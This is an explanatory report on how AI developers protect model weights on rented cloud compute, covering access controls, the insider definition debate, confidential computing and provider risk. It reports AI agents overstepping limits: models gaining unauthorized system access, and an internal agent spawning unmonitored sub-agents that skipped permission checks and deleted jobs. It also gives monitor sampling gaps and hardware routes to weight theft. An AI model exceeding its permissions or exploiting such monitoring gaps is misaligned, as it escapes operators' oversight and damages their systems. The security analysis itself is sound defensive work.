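Neither arrangement would do much to protect models that are already offered to the public through several clouds, because a state could target those copies instead. A secure site therefore makes most sense for a model that its developer hasn't released.

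## What must an AI firm still do itself, and how far must it trust its provider?

Even in a data center secure enough to keep out state attackers, an AI firm must still decide who may access its model weights and which programs may run alongside them. It must also decide how far to trust the provider's employees, because it can't see most of what they do.

### Accounts, weights, code and suppliers

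Anthropic listed ten of its own security controls in a February 2026 risk report, including several that deal with stolen logins. Employees sign in with physical security keys, and only company-managed devices can connect to systems that hold model weights. People with powerful cloud accounts must sign in again every hour. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, which is meant to make a stolen login useless on a thief's own computer.

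Other controls protect the weights directly. A second employee has to approve access to them, network limits slow down large transfers, and cloud rules stop anyone from saving the weights outside the company's protected storage. A list of plans from October 2024, still on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), adds fake model weights as bait, since anyone who opens them is probably an intruder. The plans also include scanning every outside software package before anyone downloads it and recording where each one came from.

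Outsiders can't easily judge how well Anthropic's controls work. The company's next risk report lists the same ten controls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of that report, the company blacked out its caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six.

The firm must also check suppliers its compute provider has never dealt with. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from general release. Better security at Amazon or Google would not have helped. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had accessed any model weights.

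### The firm's own agents

An AI firm whose agents broke into another company's systems would have to take responsibility, whoever owned the machines the agents ran on. OpenAI did so publicly when its models intruded on Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems while being tested without their usual safeguards. A mistake in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet.

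Agents can also do damage inside the firm. The August risk report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic's automatic monitoring covered none of them. One agent deleted many other jobs, which is how the company found out. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. A provider could hardly have prevented the deletion, because it can't distinguish an agent's command from the employee's.

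Anthropic's monitoring still has gaps. One monitor checks only 0.2 percent of certain internal traffic in which models use tools. If it picks requests at random, an agent would have to make about 350 requests to have an even chance of being checked at least once. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people and models (Anthropic, 2026).

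### What leading firms accept when they rent

Leading AI developers rent bare metal from neoclouds and usually give the operator only read access to their systems. Nanos and colleagues add that AI firms' security chiefs now take part in contract negotiations. They have reason to, because in one cluster the researchers tested, the provider kept a key that let it log in to every machine as an administrator without a password. A tenant who accepts this has to trust everyone who can use the key, and trust that nobody steals it.

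AI firms rarely publish their rental contracts, so this account relies largely on one research firm's tests and interviews. Terms also differ by provider. For example, AWS promises in its service terms that its staff can't reach customers' machines on Nitro servers. Some arrangements go beyond renting bare metal. Anthropic also offers Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. A version for US national security work runs on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that it did not monitor usage there.

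By keeping the provider out of its machines, a firm also gives up some of the provider's help.

| What the provider would otherwise do | What a bare-metal tenant has to do |
|---|---|
| Repair the hypervisor and, in ready-made services, the operating system | Track new flaws and install repairs on every server |
| Watch for intruders inside the machines | Run its own monitoring, with staff on call at all hours |
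| Run ready-made databases, login systems and key vaults | Build and maintain them, or rent them separately |
| Fix software problems on a running server | Make the change itself, or let the provider's staff in temporarily |

A firm the size of Anthropic has the resources to do this work itself, but the work takes time. In October 2026 Anthropic added data center security and platform security to its list of goals because it had a growing number of its own data centers and bare-metal machines. Most of the goals on that list are due in July 2027. A startup with two security engineers would probably be safer using its provider's ready-made services and trusting the provider's staff.

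### Are the provider's employees insiders?

Many AI developers publish safety policies that describe how they will protect their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such developers in 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's parent company provides its compute, so trusting a provider is a different question for it. Anthropic depends on outside companies, and its policy led to a detailed public argument about those companies' staff.

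In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised that models needing its ASL-3 security standard would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing their weights. It listed criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees among these attackers, but excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

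Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic's security promise must cover espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Senior executives at those companies could get people to the machines that hold Claude's weights, and Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop them. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applies the same standard everywhere it runs its models, including the cloud. Clinton later pointed to the policy's exclusion of sophisticated insiders, and Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said this exclusion put the attack outside the policy.

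They disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka and several others took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff and perhaps its contractors. Karnofsky thought it naturally included anyone with authorized access, whoever employed them. Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, whereas readers would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the providers had authorized access to the weights.

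The risk of attempted theft depends heavily on how many people have access. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is about 1 percent with 100 people and about 26 percent with 3,000.

Habryka's reading seems closer to the text, which refers to access to "systems that process model weights", not to the weights. Karnofsky was unsure why Anthropic had worded it that way. But the two disagreed less about what Anthropic should do. Karnofsky thought that, for the models of the time, the main danger was small groups of terrorists, who don't run data centers. Habryka thought it reasonable not to promise protection against major US competitors, as long as the policy made this clear.

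Anthropic's February 2026 risk report kept the same definition, which still doesn't settle whose employees count. In August, the standard still excluded sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry is stricter than its own practice. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company recommends that theft of model weights should not significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

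### When the provider is also a rival

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, so they have more use for Claude's weights than most companies do. Habryka guessed there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three had an espionage team capable of stealing the weights, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. These are one person's guesses, and nobody in the debate alleged that a provider had tried.

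Habryka also described when theft might tempt a provider. Suppose 30 percent of its share price depends on having the best model, and stealing a rival's weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely. The theft is then worth 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent of the company's value. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the theft pays off only if getting caught would cost the company less than 30 percent of its value.

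The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that the risk far outweighed any gain, because executives would go to prison and the company would suffer permanent damage. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks. Hodak's objection is strong if the company as a whole is deciding whether to steal, but weaker if a single executive or team expects to gain personally and hopes to hide the theft.

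A rival provider can also learn about a tenant's work without stealing anything. Heim and colleagues explain that providers hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Providers could probably use these to work out whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power it has used. A rival might be able to estimate the size and timing of Anthropic's next model this way, but it couldn't identify the training data or the tests Anthropic ran without access to Anthropic's code and data. A contract can forbid the provider to share billing and usage records with its own AI researchers, but the tenant would find it hard to check that the provider complied.

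### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing lets a tenant run a model on a provider's server without giving the provider's staff a readable copy of the weights. It usually works like this:

1. The AI firm encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a service that it controls.
2. The rented server's processor sets up a protected area and encrypts that area's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The hypervisor and the provider's staff see only scrambled data.
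3. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs a statement containing it. This step is called *attestation*. The statement also includes a random number that the firm has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old statement.
4. The firm's key service checks the signature, the random number and the fingerprint.
5. If all three are right, the service sends the key in a form that only the protected area can read, and the weights are decrypted there.

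An AI chip attached to the server has to pass a similar check before it receives the weights.

The tenant still has to trust the maker of the hardware that signs the statement. With chips from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, that is the chip maker. AWS offers attestation based on its own Nitro hardware, so a tenant who uses it has to trust AWS's statements about its own systems. Wilson acknowledges in the AWS presentation that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". The tenant also has to trust its own software, because a correct fingerprint shows only that the expected program is running, and that program may have flaws.

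### What physical access can still defeat

Confidential computing protects the weights better in some places than in others. The table is based on the description of Nvidia's recent chips in *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026).

| Where the weights are | Protection | Could someone with physical access read them? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between the processor and the AI chip | Encryption | Not by recording the traffic alone |
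| Moving between AI chips in the same protected group | Encryption and identity checks | Not by recording the traffic alone |
| In the AI chip's own memory | Access rules, but no encryption | Possibly, by probing the hardware |

Chip makers leave the AI chip's memory unencrypted because the chip reads the model's weights repeatedly as it produces an answer, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. Access rules stop other programs from reading this memory, but they may not stop someone who attaches equipment to the hardware.

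According to Jain and colleagues, an experiment called Hermes showed that someone with physical access to an unprotected server could record the traffic between its processor and its AI chip and reconstruct an entire neural network without errors. Encrypting that traffic should prevent this attack, but not one on the chip's memory. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could also make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the firm's key service would then send that machine the key to the weights.

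Guards and confidential computing therefore work best together. Far more people can usually reach a server over a network than can open its case, and guards can watch the few who open it. Guards can stop a thief or a dishonest technician, but they normally work for the provider or its landlord, so a firm that fears the provider itself can't rely on them. That firm would need its own cameras, locks or staff at the site, or its own data center.

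Confidential computing also slows AI models, by roughly 10 to 20 percent according to Jain and colleagues, who report that most models run without confidential computing. If Anthropic had to buy 10 percent more computing power to make up for the delay, it would pay about $560 million more per quarter at its spending rate in the second quarter of 2026. Every machine involved also has to support the method, which is difficult for a firm that uses four families of chips.

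CloakLM, software by Jain and colleagues, scatters a model's weights around the AI chip's memory, so that a thief who copies the memory gets the pieces in the wrong order. In tests with the Llama and Qwen models, it hardly slowed them down. It is meant to make theft harder, but it doesn't work against someone who controls the server's operating system and can see where each piece went.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance. AI firms may be adopting it more slowly than one would expect from that ranking. Anthropic had a study of using it throughout model development among its candidate projects in February 2026, but chose two others (*Previous goals*, 2026). The company may still use confidential computing in some of its systems.

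One of the chosen projects checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that someone had secretly altered or replaced a model on a provider's machines, but not that someone had copied it. The other project tested how Anthropic would work under extreme security. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future".

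### What each extra provider costs

Using several providers gives a firm more chips than any one of them might supply, keeps its models running when one provider fails, and increases its bargaining power. A firm that can move its work elsewhere can also insist on better security. But each provider that runs a model needs a copy of the weights, so the firm has to trust that provider's staff and subcontractors too.

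The weakest provider can account for most of the risk of theft. Suppose a firm stores its model weights with four providers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 3.9 percent. If the firm adds a fifth provider with a 10 percent chance, the total rises to about 13.5 percent. Fixing or dropping the fifth provider would reduce the risk much more than improving the first four.

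Anthropic's August risk report acknowledges that the company is exposed to more attacks as it adds computing power from providers whose security is at different stages of development. Anthropic also expects thieves to become more interested in the weights as it makes a model's abilities harder to copy from its answers.

Checking providers takes work too. If a firm uses eight providers and each has five subcontractors who can reach the machines, it has 48 companies to examine, and the list changes whenever one of them hires a new subcontractor. Few firms could examine all 48 closely, so it is more practical to start a new provider on work that doesn't involve valuable weights, such as small experiments or older models, and move the best models there only after the provider has passed the firm's own tests.
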